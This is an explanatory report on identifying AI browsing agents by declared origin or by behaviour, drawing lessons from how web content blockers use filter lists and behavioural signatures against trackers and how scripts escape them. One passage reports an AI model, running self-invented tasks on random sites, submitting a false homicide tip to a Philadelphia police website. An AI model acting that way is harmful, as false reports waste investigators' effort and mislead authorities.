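# Identifying AI systems by behaviour or by declared origin: lessons from web content blocking

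## Judging a program by its origin or by its behaviour

A content blocker is software in or beside a web browser that stops unwanted parts of a page, mostly advertising and tracking scripts, from loading or running. Most content blockers use a list of known trackers' addresses and stop the browser from fetching scripts from those addresses. Chen, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Web Content Blocking With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures*, argued that address is the wrong criterion, because users object to what a script does and a tracker's operator can easily move it to a new address. Instead, they ran scripts in a modified browser, recorded what each one did, and used those records to recognise known trackers.

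Websites now face a similar choice about their visitors. An AI browsing agent uses a language model to operate a web browser and carry out a user's task, such as booking a flight. A site can try to identify such an agent by the name it gives, perhaps backed by a cryptographic signature, or by how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) argue in *FP-Agent* against relying on names, because agents declare themselves voluntarily and operators with bad intentions can leave theirs undeclared. Their argument closely resembles the older one against relying on addresses.

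The choice is more pressing because so much web traffic is automated. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, put automated systems at 57.5% of requests for web content in June 2026. That figure includes all bots, not only AI agents.

If origin labels failed for scripts, perhaps websites should identify AI agents by behaviour. That depends partly on how similar the two situations are, and partly on what a site's operators want to know when they try to identify a visitor.

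### How a page loads scripts, and what tracking is

To load a web page, the browser fetches a document from the address that the user typed or clicked. The document refers to other files, such as images, fonts, style sheets, and scripts, which are small programs that run inside the page. The browser fetches these too, often from servers that belong to other organisations. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), published by W3C, the web's main standards body, notes that the user nevertheless has the impression of dealing with a single site. W3C's specification for HTML, the language of web pages, gives two ways to include a script. A page's author can write the script's text directly into the page or give the address of an external file. A blocker that matches addresses can pick out only the external file, because a script written into the page has no address of its own.

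The site the user meant to visit is the first party, and anyone else whose material the page loads is a third party. Web Almanac's *Third Parties*, a chapter of a yearly survey of the web, gives the example of a site that shows cat pictures from a second site, which is a third party there but becomes the first party when somebody visits it directly. In the survey's 2025 edition, more than nine in ten pages loaded something from a third party, and the median page made 83 third-party requests on desktop. Third-party scripts also load scripts from elsewhere. The median chain was three scripts deep and the longest was 2,285, so a site's owner may well not know everyone whose code runs on the page.

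Much of this supports ordinary functions: payments, video or fonts. Some of it is tracking, which W3C defines as collecting data about a particular user's activity across several distinct contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where the activity took place. WebKit's *Tracking Prevention Policy*, which governs the browser engine inside Apple's Safari, defines tracking more broadly, to include data collection on a single website. Web Almanac's *Privacy* found at least one third-party tracker on 75% of pages, but it counts site analytics (visitor statistics for a site's owner) as tracking, and some of those trackers might not qualify under W3C's narrower definition.

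The classic tracking method uses a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and later sends back. For example, a third party's script on a news site stores a number in a cookie. If the user then opens a shop that loads material from the same third party, and the browser permits such cookies, the browser sends the number back to the company, which can link the two visits. Another method uses a script to read the fonts, language settings, screen size and hardware details that the browser reports, without storing anything. This combination, called a browser fingerprint, may be rare enough to identify one machine.

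### What a site can learn about a visitor

A site can observe much less about its visitors than a browser can observe about a script. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) groups the available evidence by how it reaches the server. Any connection provides the visitor's network address and usually the opening exchange of an encrypted session, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The software can also send optional information, such as login credentials or the user-agent string, a line of text in the request headers that names the software and that any client can copy. The server adds a few details, such as the time of the request.

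Evidence of origin is often weak for browsing agents. Many control an ordinary Chromium-based browser, as Wang and colleagues point out, and therefore send the same generic user-agent string as millions of people. An agent running on a user's laptop also connects from a home network address.

A site can learn more once its page is open, because its scripts can record what the visitor does there. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website that logged clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movement, sampling the mouse about every 16 milliseconds. Their script held the log in memory and normally sent it only when the visitor left or hid the page, so that logging would not add requests to the traffic under study. Wang and colleagues collected similar events on their own site and turned each visit into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features.

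A server cannot see what happens to its response after sending it. A person may read the article, or a program may store it for a larger system, and Cloudflare observes that the request usually looks valid in either case.

### Labels, signatures, fingerprints and rules

A provenance label marks something as trusted or distrusted because of its source, which may be a domain, an address, a declared name or a cryptographic key. The filter lists that most content blockers rely on consist of such labels, as does a site's list of approved crawlers.

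There are three other ways to use behaviour. A behavioural signature is a record of a program's actions, which a detector matches exactly against the records of known programs. A behavioural fingerprint is a looser, statistical pattern of actions, such as typing rhythm, from which a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples) infers the kind of visitor. A conduct rule allows or forbids an action regardless of who performs it. WebKit comes close to relying only on conduct rules, since it tries to prevent all cross-site tracking and grants no exceptions to particular companies. However, it reserves the right to impose extra restrictions on specific parties that circumvent its protections, and those restrictions would depend on a provenance label.

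One tracking script shows the differences. The script reads a visitor's ID number from a cookie, creates an image element on the page and puts the number in the image's address, so the browser sends the number to a tracking company when it fetches the image. A filter list contains the script's address.

A site owner can copy the script, unchanged, to a new address on the site's own domain. The filter list then misses it until somebody reports the new address, and the owner can move it again. A behavioural signature still matches, because the copy performs the same actions in the same order.

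A programmer can rewrite the script so that it looks different but tracks in the same way. Renaming things or encrypting the code doesn't change the script's actions, so the signature still matches. But some actions can happen in any order, and shuffling them breaks the match, even though the visitor's number still reaches the tracking company. Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method, along with spreading the work over several cooperating scripts. A statistical classifier might still score the shuffled version as a probable tracker, since most of its actions remain, and a rule against sending a visitor's number to another company covers every version.

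A harmless script, such as one that remembers a shopping basket, may share library code with the tracker. It also reads a cookie and loads an image, but from the shop's own server. The signatures that Chen and colleagues built record only the types of the actions and page elements involved, so the two scripts could produce the same signature. To make such false matches rare, they kept only signatures with at least 13 actions on at least 4 page elements, but they still thought it nearly certain that some benign code on the web would match. The filter list handles this case better, because it would not block the basket script unless the shop had packed both scripts into one file.

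The conduct rule also classifies the basket script correctly in principle, but it is difficult to enforce. WebKit acknowledges that it often has no technical means of distinguishing valid uses of a technique from tracking, so it restricts the technique for everybody and accepts some damage. It lists fraud prevention, single sign-on and bot detection among the practices that may suffer.

Exact signatures suited scripts because the researchers controlled the browser that ran them and could log what they did. A website does not control the machine that runs an agent, so work on recognising agents has used fingerprints, which give a probable identification rather than a definite match or non-match.

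### Four questions about an AI visitor

"Identifying an AI system" can mean establishing that a visitor is automated, working out which product it is, finding out who is responsible for it, or deciding whether its action is acceptable. These tasks can be very different, as a false murder tip from 2026 shows, but people tend to treat them as one.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been instructed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder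 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to October 7. Marking a message as spam does not require deciding whether a person or a program wrote it, so for 81 days the site had a usable answer to the question about conduct but none to the other three.

The mark kept detectives from working on an invented lead, which would have been the worst outcome. They might still have investigated a more plausible tip despite the mark. The mark also didn't identify anyone the police could complain to, so they depended on the company coming forward.

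Detecting that a website visitor is automated does not identify the product, since search crawlers, scrapers and shopping assistants are all automated. The line between automated and human visitors is also blurring. Cloudflare mentions an executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who has a program buy tickets in the middle of the night.

Identifying the product does not establish who is responsible. Three of the six agent products that Kang and colleagues studied, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, are open-source frameworks, and in the experiment all three ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. A classifier that correctly reports "Browser Use" identifies software that anyone can download, but the person who gave the instruction remains unknown, and the company whose model carried it out may too. In Philadelphia the maker of the model was also running it, which made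 responsibility unusually easy to assign once the facts were known. Web Bot Auth, a protocol by which automated clients sign their requests, can prove which service sent a request, but not which customer was behind it.

An action isn't acceptable just because someone is responsible for it. A crawler from a well-known company can still overload a small site. As Cloudflare writes, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. Wang and colleagues designed the classifier in *FP-Agent* to detect agents regardless of intent, leaving site owners to decide what to do with the result.

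### Precision, recall and F1

Any of these methods will make mistakes, and precision and recall measure them. Suppose a site gets 100 visits, 20 of them from AI agents, and a detector flags 16 visits, 12 of them correctly. It has wrongly flagged four human visits and missed eight agent visits. Its precision, the share of flagged visits that are from agents, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of agent visits that it flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

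F1 combines the two measures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A detector that raised an alarm at every visit would have perfect recall and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average would be 0.60, but F1 is only 0.33. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even easier to inflate, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 80 of the 100 visits. Precision also changes with the base rate, the share of all visitors that belong to the target group, even when the detector stays the same.

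F1 weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a site may not. A shop that turns away a paying customer loses a sale, while one more agent looking at prices may do it little harm. A police tip line might reasonably consider it worse to let an agent in, though it might not if the visitor it turned away was a real witness. Chen and colleagues had to make an assumption about precision and recall before they could count anything. They assumed that filter lists have high precision and low recall, so what the lists block deserves blocking, but they miss much else that does.

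## How content blockers use address lists and how scripts escape them

For more than twenty years, filter list maintainers have tried to keep up with trackers by describing addresses more precisely. Site owners have kept running the same code from unlisted addresses or without any address.

### From whole domains to patterns and exceptions

The oldest method uses the hosts file, a text file that a computer checks before it asks the network where to find a domain. If a user pairs a tracker's domain with a dead address in that file, programs on the machine can no longer reach the tracker by name. Chen and colleagues recount that volunteers compiled and shared such files, and trackers responded by moving to domains that also served content people wanted. A hosts file can't block the tracker without blocking that content, because it blocks either everything on a domain or nothing.

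Filter lists can block one file on a server and allow others. Each blocking rule is a line of text that describes all or part of an address, and the blocker compares every request with the rules before the browser sends it. According to EasyList's own history, Rick Petnel started the list in spring 2005 for a browser extension called Adblock, and wanted it to be "simple, effective, easy to understand [and] easy to edit". In November 2006 the rules against web bugs, tiny images used for tracking, became a separate list, now called EasyPrivacy.

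The EasyPrivacy rule `||google-analytics.com/analytics.js` targets the script of Google Analytics, a service that tells site owners about their visitors. In the notation described in Adblock Plus' *How to write filters*, the two bars tie the pattern to the beginning of a domain name. The rule therefore matches the script's address with or without "www", over encrypted or unencrypted connections. The pattern has no end marker, so it also matches when a version number follows the file name. It doesn't match a longer name such as notgoogle-analytics.com, or an address on another site that contains Google's address as a parameter. It also doesn't match `ga.js`, an older Google Analytics script on the same server, or a copy of `analytics.js` on any other domain.

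List authors can make a rule broader or narrower. An asterisk matches any run of characters, so `banner*.gif` still works when a site renames banner123.gif to banner456.gif. The option `$third-party` limits a rule to requests to domains other than the page's own. Broad patterns can block too much. The rule `adv`, for example, blocks advertising but also a page called advice.html. The author can then narrow the rule or add an exception, which begins with `@@` and overrides any blocking rule that matches the same request.

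Address lists need exceptions because blocking some trackers breaks the sites that use them. In *google-analytics.com/*, an old thread on the Adblock Plus forum, se224141 asked why nothing blocked Google Analytics. Another member replied that EasyPrivacy had dropped its filter the day before because it broke a lot of sites. A site's own code may wait for the tracker's file and fail when it doesn't arrive. Adblock Plus can now answer such a request with an empty script, so the page still gets a valid file.

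Whole-domain blocking makes this harder to repair. AdGuard, another maker of blocking software, also filters by domain name, where, as with a hosts file, it can only block or allow a whole domain. In a GitHub discussion, one participant complained that this was breaking sites, noted that AdGuard's address-level list already had more than 200 exceptions, and argued for allowing Google Analytics at the domain level. *Blocking Tracking JavaScript at the Function Granularity* (Amjad, Munir and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular filter lists contain more than 6,000 exceptions to let through tracking scripts that sites depend on.

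### Tools that learn their labels

Some blockers rely on observed behaviour instead of a filter list. Privacy Badger, a browser extension, monitors third parties as the user browses and blocks those it detects tracking. Safari's Intelligent Tracking Prevention also used observed behaviour to determine which domains to restrict. But as Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2020, both tools ended up labelling domains. They enforced those labels by origin, so a tracker could escape its label by moving to a new domain.

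A tool that learns from behaviour also depends on its definition of tracking. EFF, the digital-rights organisation that makes Privacy Badger, acknowledged that the extension's definition had left out Google Analytics, although almost every popular list compiled by people included it. The Google Analytics script runs as part of the page and stores its cookie under the visited site's own domain. Privacy Badger's heuristics did not count this as tracking, but a person who knew the service's purpose could add it to a list.

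NoScript, another extension, blocks every script until the user makes an exception, so it does not need to recognise trackers. Chen and colleagues describe this as one very general label of distrust. It stops scripts from unfamiliar addresses, but the user has to decide which scripts to allow, and those exceptions are again tied to addresses.

### Moving and inlining code

The simplest way to escape an address list is to move the script to a new address. When Chen and colleagues visited 100,000 popular sites in October 2019, they found 5,283 sites using copies of Google Analytics from 125 addresses that the lists did not block. One site, messari.io, served a slightly outdated copy under the name `wutangtrack.js`.

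A new address does not prove evasion, even if that file name looks like a joke at the blockers' expense. A company may require all code to come from its own servers for security reasons, or may want a server closer to its users. The lists miss the copy either way. Chen and colleagues therefore classified the mechanism and made no claim about motives.

Maintainers can sometimes anticipate that a script will move to a new address. Dynatrace sells a script that monitors a web application's performance and its users' actions. EasyPrivacy had one rule blocking third-party requests to Dynatrace's domain and another blocking addresses containing `/ruxitagentjs`, the name of the version that customers host themselves. The second rule worked wherever the customer put the file, as long as the name stayed the same.

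On its own website, Dynatrace avoided both rules by inlining the script, which means writing its code directly into the page, so neither rule had an address to match. All 203,000 lines of the library were in the page's header. Blocking the page would have stopped the tracker but also blocked the content the visitor wanted.

Adblock Plus can partly solve the same problem for advertisements. If an ad is part of the page's text, a different kind of rule can find the element by its name or other attributes and hide it. Hiding an element doesn't stop a tracking script, which displays nothing. Adblock Plus can also forbid all scripts on a page, including inline ones, but this also disables the useful ones. At the time of their study, uBlock Origin, another popular blocker, could filter some inline scripts in Firefox, but Chen and colleagues considered the method rare and easy to get around.

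Inlining can slow a site's pages. Browsers generally can't save an inline script for the next page, so they download it again, and a long script can delay when the page appears. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues found far fewer inlined trackers than moved ones.

### Bundling and shared libraries

A bundled tracker does have an address, but shares it with code the page needs. For example, EasyPrivacy blocked Microsoft's Insights, a package for recording what visitors do, at the address where Microsoft supplied it. But Lindex.com, a clothing retailer's site, served Insights in a single file with Vue.js and Mustache, two ordinary libraries for building pages. A list author who found that file could block it and probably break the site, or allow it and let Insights run.

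Lindex had packed the file with Webpack, a standard tool that combines a site's many scripts into a few optimised ones. Browserify and Parcel do the same job. These tools also shorten the names inside the code, which makes a script harder to recognise by simple text matching. A developer who uses one to make a site faster may therefore defeat a filter list without having thought about content blockers. Amjad and colleagues cite a figure that 17% of the 1,000 most popular sites use Webpack.

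Better detection doesn't resolve the dilemma. When Amjad and colleagues alerted the filter lists' maintainers to a sample of scripts that mixed tracking with useful functions, the maintainers replied that they already knew about the tracking and had left the scripts alone for fear of breaking sites. For these scripts at least, the lists had low recall because they could only block whole scripts, and finding more trackers would not have improved it.

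A shared library causes a related problem. Adobe's Visitor API recognises returning visitors. According to Chen and colleagues, sites never load it directly; other programs, many of them made by Adobe, include it. EasyPrivacy blocked some of those programs by their address. But Ferguson's site, for example, ran the library inside its own "setup" code, which no rule covered.

At Lindex, a complete script that the lists already blocked had reappeared inside a larger file. Ferguson's setup code shared only a component with a blocked program, and the two programs could otherwise be entirely different. Such a component has no single address, so the list maintainers would have to find every program that includes it and decide, for each one, whether the site would work without the rest of that program.

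### Disguising a third party as part of the site

A site can also make a tracking company's server look like its own. Before connecting to a domain, a browser looks up its numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The reply may contain a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. Suppose the owner of news.com makes metrics.news.com an alias for a tracker's server. When the page loads a script from metrics.news.com, the browser follows the alias and connects to the tracker. A blocker that checks only the requested address classifies the script as part of the news site.

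CNAME cloaking makes requests to a tracker appear to go to the site's own domain, so they match neither a rule against the tracker's domain nor a rule limited to third-party requests. The browser also treats the tracker's cookies as the site's own, so blocking third-party cookies has no effect on them. However, the tracker can't easily use a cookie that belongs to one site, such as news.com, to identify the same person on another.

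*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates the first documented cases of cloaked tracking to 2014. In *The CNAME of the Game*, Dimova, Acar and colleagues (2021) looked for 13 companies that offered it and found at least one of them on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Between December 2018 and October 2020, the number of sites using these companies grew by 21%, while the number using popular conventional trackers fell by 3%. Almost 94% of the sites with a cloaked tracker also had an ordinary third-party one, so cloaking mostly supplemented the older method.

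Some of this was clearly meant to get around privacy protections. Dimova and colleagues visited the same sites twice, once presenting their browser as Chrome and once as Safari, which restricts tracking more. One of the companies, Criteo, used first-party tracking only when the browser appeared to be Safari.

Cloaking makes a list much longer, since the maintainers need an entry for every site that uses a tracker instead of one entry for the tracker. Frogeye publishes a list of these disguised subdomains. A blocker can also look up the real name behind an alias and check it against its list. uBlock Origin did this in Firefox and caught four trackers that it missed in Chrome, where extensions could not make the lookup.

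Sites no longer need the alias. In server-side tracking, the browser sends its data to an address belonging to the site, and a server there forwards the data to the tracking company. In *SST-Guard*, Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues (2026) found Google Analytics running this way on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites. Most used a separate subdomain, but only 26.5% of those subdomains relied on a CNAME record. The others pointed straight to a numerical address, so looking up the name would not reveal an alias.

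One rule against Google's domain used to protect visitors to every site that sent data there. With server-side tracking, each site can choose its own subdomain and path. Jazlan and colleagues found that EasyPrivacy still blocked 93.5% of the requests they had identified, because a few general rules matched Google's standard path, `/g/collect`, and the standard order of the parameters after it, which most site owners had kept. The protection was fragile, since 166 sites had changed enough of these defaults to get every request through. Another group of 223 sites encoded the parameters so that the standard text no longer appeared in the address, and the list missed some of these sites.

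Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026), in *From Third-Party to First-Party*, were much more pessimistic, concluding that existing lists are largely ineffective against first-party tracking. They counted more broadly than Jazlan and colleagues, who looked for a single product with a recognisable format. Böttger and colleagues looked for any first-party cookie that seemed to hold a lasting identifier, and found one on over 54% of the sites they analysed. That share probably includes some harmless cases. When they checked 100 sampled cookies by hand, 60% related directly to advertising, 33% could serve tracking but also had other uses such as bot protection, and 7% had no direct connection to tracking. They also could not see what the sites' servers did with the data.

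They nevertheless responded with another set of address rules, deriving 181 patterns from the parameters in tracking requests. These patterns blocked 63% more first-party tracking requests than the existing lists, with little damage to pages. Such rules come close to describing behaviour, because the parameters reveal what the script is sending, but they still depend on the site leaving the parameters readable.

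### Delivery and behaviour

Chen and colleagues attribute the escapes they studied to blockers filtering scripts by how they are delivered, when users object to what the scripts do. A site can change how it delivers a script more easily than what the script does, since changing the behaviour may mean changing the business that depends on it. They propose that a good blocker should leave the browser in the same state after the same code runs, however the site delivered or packaged it.

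This explains moving and inlining well, since the code stays the same and only its delivery changes. Bundling raises a further difficulty, because even a tool that judged the behaviour of the Lindex file perfectly would face the same choice if it could only accept or reject the whole file. Chen and colleagues therefore argue for judging a unit smaller than a file but larger than a single operation, such as reading a cookie, which harmless scripts also perform.

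Server-side tracking is harder to fit into the diagnosis. Many users would object to their data being passed to another company, but this happens on a server that no browser tool can observe. The script's visible behaviour also changes, because it sends data only to the site the user chose to visit. Jazlan and colleagues could still recognise Google Analytics because the identifiers it sends keep their format, but they concede that a tracker that translated its data on the server could escape detection.

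Address lists have practical advantages despite the mismatch. A rule works before the browser downloads anything, and Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020) cite estimates that filter lists save users between 13% and 34% of network data. They also call list-building largely ad hoc. But anyone can read a rule and see what it blocks, though that includes the company it is meant to stop.

Mistakes are also easy to correct. Four people maintain EasyList with help from a forum, and when a user reports a problem, one edit fixes it for everybody. After Jazlan and colleagues reported gaps in EasyPrivacy, its maintainers added 26 rules. Chen and colleagues criticised the reliance on addresses, but they still turned the moved scripts they found into 586 new filter rules, many of which the maintainers accepted. Their behavioural method had to let each script run before it could detect it, whereas a list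 can stop the next visitor's browser from fetching the script.

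## Signatures built from what a script does

*Detecting Filter List Evasion With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures*, by Chen, Snyder and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2021), measures how often scripts that filter lists already block also run from places the lists don't cover. The researchers collected behavioural signatures on tens of thousands of sites and looked for unlisted scripts whose signatures matched those of listed ones. They only sketched a blocker, so this title is more accurate than the 2020 preprint's, which was about improving content blocking.

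### Attributing events to scripts

A record of a script's behaviour is useful only if the actions in it belong to that script, which is hard to establish in an ordinary browser. A script can give the browser a function to run later, or assemble new code as text and run that. It can also set the address of an image element, as Google Analytics does, which makes the browser send a request. A logger in the JavaScript engine alone would miss that request, while network logs alone would not show which script caused it.

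Chen and colleagues therefore modified V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript, and Blink, the part that builds and lays out the page. They extended PageGraph, a tool from the browser company Brave, where two of the four researchers worked. PageGraph represents everything that happens on a page as a graph. The nodes are scripts, page elements, downloaded files and the browser's cookie store, and the edges are actions, such as a script changing an image. PageGraph also keeps the events in order, so a researcher can replay them and trace each one to the script responsible.

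The tool puts accuracy ahead of convenience. According to Brave's *PageGraph* documentation, the browser deliberately crashes if a download finishes with no record of its start, or if it can't determine which script called a function. Brave tries to keep such crashes to between 5% and 10% of pages. That rate is acceptable in a survey of 100,000 sites, but few people would tolerate it in everyday browsing.

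### One turn of the event loop

Most JavaScript on a page runs on a single thread, so only one script executes at a time. A script runs until it finishes its immediate work, and then the browser takes the next task from its queue, such as responding to a click or an expired timer. Each uninterrupted run is called an event-loop turn, and Chen and colleagues built a separate signature for each turn.

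They wanted a unit larger than a single operation and smaller than a file, and a turn is both. In one turn, for example, Google Analytics reads cookies several times, checks the time and the user-agent string, sets a timer, and creates and modifies an image. Harmless scripts do each of these things, but few do all of them in the same order. A turn is also easy to find in the graph. While a script is running, its actions get consecutive numbers and all connect to the same script node. When another script starts running, the new actions connect to a different node.

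Some events can't go into a signature, because their order changes from one visit to the next even when the code stays the same. Scripts create, insert, change and delete page elements, read and write browser storage, and set timers in a fixed order. But a timer may go off before or after some other event, and most network requests start and finish in an unpredictable order. Chen and colleagues left such events out of the final signature, along with anything that happened in frames from other sites.

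### From events to a hash

The algorithm starts from events that matter for privacy. Chen and colleagues counted only browser storage use, including cookies, and network requests, reasoning that trackers commonly store an identifier and must eventually send one. They left the functions used for browser fingerprinting to future work, although a script that fingerprints a machine and sends the result still makes a network request.

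For each of these events, the algorithm finds the script responsible. If there isn't one, for example because the page's HTML loaded an image, it stops. Otherwise it looks at the events just before and after those already collected. If one of these connects to the same part of the graph, the algorithm adds it and repeats the step until there is nothing more to add. The result is a subgraph of what the script did during that turn.

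The algorithm then removes the events whose order varies, puts the remaining edges and nodes in chronological order, and records only the type of each one, discarding details such as addresses and cookie values. It applies SHA-256 to the resulting text, a standard function that converts any text into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives an unrelated one.

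A three-line tracker shows how this works:

```
var visitor = document.cookie;
var pixel = document.createElement("img");
pixel.src = "//tracker.example/log?id=" + visitor;
```

In simplified form, it produces four events:

| Order | Event | Starting point for the algorithm? | Part of the hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The script reads the cookie store | Yes (storage) | Yes |
| 2 | The script creates an image element | No | Yes |
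| 3 | The script sets the image's address | No | Yes |
| 4 | The browser requests the image | Yes (network) | No, because its order can vary |

The algorithm can start from the first event or the last, and it collects all four either way. The hash covers only the first three. The algorithm uses the fourth, the request that carries the visitor's number to the tracker, only to help find the turn.

Renaming `visitor` to `a` and `pixel` to `b` doesn't change the list of types or the hash, because the graph doesn't contain variable names. Replacing `tracker.example` with another domain has no effect either, because the algorithm discards addresses. The signature is therefore independent of where the script comes from and where it sends its data. For the same reason, a harmless script, such as the one that remembers a shopping basket, can share a tracker's signature.

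If the programmer inserts a line after the first to create an empty, invisible page element, the visitor's number still reaches the tracker, but the list has an extra entry and the hash no longer matches. Adding two numbers at the same point wouldn't change the hash, because PageGraph doesn't record arithmetic. The tracker's hash would also stay the same if a different script created the empty element in its own turn. A tracker's author who knew the method could therefore avoid matching a signature by adding one harmless line, which is even easier than reordering the existing actions.

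Exact matching can also miss code that nobody has tried to disguise. A script might write a new cookie on a person's first visit and only read it on the second, which would give it two signatures. Chen and colleagues expected many functions to have several signatures, but a limited number, and suggested that more crawling would collect more of them.

### When bundled code still matches

Chen and colleagues describe their signatures as robust against bundling, but their algorithm suggests that this robustness depends on what the rest of the bundle does in the same turn.

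*Unbundle-Rewrite-Rebundle* (Ali, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) explains how Webpack builds a bundle. It wraps each original module in a function, then wraps all of them in one larger function that runs as soon as the file loads. That function starts an entry module, which calls the others when it needs them. The browser treats the bundle as one script. If a tracker and a menu library both change the page during start-up, their actions belong to the same script and the same turn, so the algorithm groups them together. The resulting signature covers both, so it won't match the signature of the tracker alone.

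The tracker would still match if the other modules did nothing that goes into a signature during that turn. This can easily happen, since many modules only define functions for later use. The tracker would also match if it ran in a separate turn, for example after a timer or a click. One such turn is enough, because Chen and colleagues counted a script as a match if any of its signatures matched. Scripts that produced signatures had 2.54 on average, so a bundle with a mixed start-up turn may still match on a later turn.

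In their limitations section, Chen and colleagues don't mention modules that share a turn. Elsewhere they write that their approach can detect tracking code whenever it executes, bundled or not, which seems too strong. Their survey can't show whether the claim is true, because they looked for bundles only among scripts whose signatures had already matched.

### Which behaviour counts as tracking

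Chen and colleagues used EasyList and EasyPrivacy to decide which signatures were harmful, so their method does not determine whether unfamiliar behaviour is harmful. If either list blocked a script and no exception let it through, they labelled all of the script's signatures harmful. If an unlisted script shared one of those signatures, they counted it as known tracking or advertising code that had escaped the lists. They treated all other signatures as benign.

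A completely new tracker would therefore count as benign until a list maintainer noticed it. Once a maintainer has listed one address, the signatures extend that decision to copies of the code elsewhere.

The signatures also inherit the lists' mistakes. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by removing a few rules, such as one for imx.to, that blocked every script on a site, whether good or bad. But a listed script may also have harmless turns, such as one that saves a display setting, and the labelling rule labels the signatures of those turns harmful too.

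Very short signatures match far too many scripts. Countless scripts could share the toy tracker's three hashed actions, for example. To find a suitable minimum size, Chen and colleagues first required signatures to have at least 5 edges and 4 nodes, then drew 25 random matches between a listed script and an unlisted one. An expert read the code to check whether both scripts contained the same code and did the same thing. Whenever the expert found a false match, they raised the minimum and drew another 25. They stopped at 13 edges and 4 nodes, when a sample contained no false matches.

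Twenty-five clean matches are fairly weak evidence. Even if 11% of matches were false, a random sample of 25 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty, and drawing new samples until one comes out clean makes a lucky result more likely. Still, the check was sensible because it compared the code and not just the records of its behaviour.

Listed and unlisted scripts had 5,473 distinct signatures in common. Chen and colleagues discarded 3,472 of them for falling below the minimum size, which left 2,001. The discarded signatures matched 150,400 unlisted scripts, while the ones they kept matched 3,589. Some of the 150,400 were probably trackers, but there was no way to tell which from the signatures. The researchers say they preferred precision to recall.

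### What the crawl found

On October 23 and 24, 2019, an automated browser visited the home pages of the 100,000 most popular sites in a ranking by Alexa, a web-traffic company. It stayed on each page for 60 seconds without logging in or clicking anything, so the data excludes scripts that run only after a user logs in or clicks. PageGraph recorded 87,941 sites. Chen and colleagues also report that 4,286 sites used features that PageGraph could not attribute correctly, mainly module scripts, a newer kind of script. It is unclear how those sites were counted, because 88,035 sites responded, only 94 more than PageGraph recorded.

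The crawl produced 1,995,444 signatures, of which 400,166 were distinct. The paper's detailed results show that the larger number covers scripts of every kind, although the abstract attributes it to the 11,212 scripts that the lists blocked.

The 3,589 unlisted scripts that matched appeared 12,044 times on 10,973 sites, or 12.48% of the sites recorded. The most popular sites were about as likely to have one as less popular sites.

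Chen and colleagues compared each script's structure with that of the blocked script sharing its signature to find out how it had escaped blocking. They used syntax trees, which represent how a program's parts fit together and leave out the names its author chose. An identical tree at a new address meant that the script had moved, and an identical tree in the page itself meant inlining. They classified a case as bundling if the blocked script's whole tree appeared inside a larger one, and as common code if the two scripts had only a substantial part in common.

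| How the code escaped | Distinct scripts | Share of scripts | Appearances | Share of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to another address | 720 | 20.06% | 7,924 | 65.79% |
| Inlined | 498 | 13.88% | 498 | 4.13% |
| Bundled | 85 | 2.37% | 117 | 0.97% |
| Common code | 2,286 | 63.69% | 3,505 | 29.10% |

The published table gives 2.37% for inlined scripts and 13.88% for bundled ones. The counts show that these two figures are swapped, and the table above corrects them.

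Bundling was probably more common than the 85 scripts suggest. A bundle would not have matched at all if the tracker shared all its turns with other active modules. Webpack and similar tools can also remove unused parts of a library. A tracker trimmed this way no longer has its whole original tree, so it would count as common code. Ali and colleagues, who match the structure of code before it runs, later found bundled copies of just three libraries on 7% of the 10,000 most popular sites, though bundling may also have become more common in the meantime.

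Most of the 12,044 appearances look more like gaps in the lists than like evasion. According to the paper's ranking of hosts, 6,412 came from four addresses on google-analytics.com. Another 2,455 came from addthis.com, whose sharing buttons also tracked visitors. Together these make up 74% of the total. These scripts were still on their makers' own servers, and the lists blocked some files from those servers but not others, whether by oversight or through exceptions.

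Chen and colleagues found unblocked copies of Google Analytics on 5,283 sites, but as many as 5,157 sites loaded some unblocked matching script from Google's own domain. If these are mostly the same sites, as seems likely from the similar counts, only a hundred or so had moved the script elsewhere, and a few new rules would have covered almost all the rest. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge in the final version of their paper that they did not establish which of two matching scripts came first.

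The distinction makes little difference to visitors to those sites, since known tracking code ran in their browsers either way. But it does affect the argument that address lists are fundamentally the wrong tool, because adding a missing rule is much easier than keeping up with a site owner who keeps moving a script.

### Comparison with matching text or structure

Hashing the text of a script is a much simpler way to recognise a copy, because it requires no modified browser and the blocker can check a file before it runs. Chen and colleagues found that 411 of the 720 moved scripts had exactly the same text as a blocked script. Text hashes would have missed the other 309, or 43%.

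Text hashes caught 7,515 of the 7,924 times that a moved script appeared on a site, or 95%, because the most widely used scripts tended to be exact copies. For someone browsing the web, the share of appearances caught is the more relevant figure. However, text hashes do little against bundled or common code, because the surrounding file is always different.

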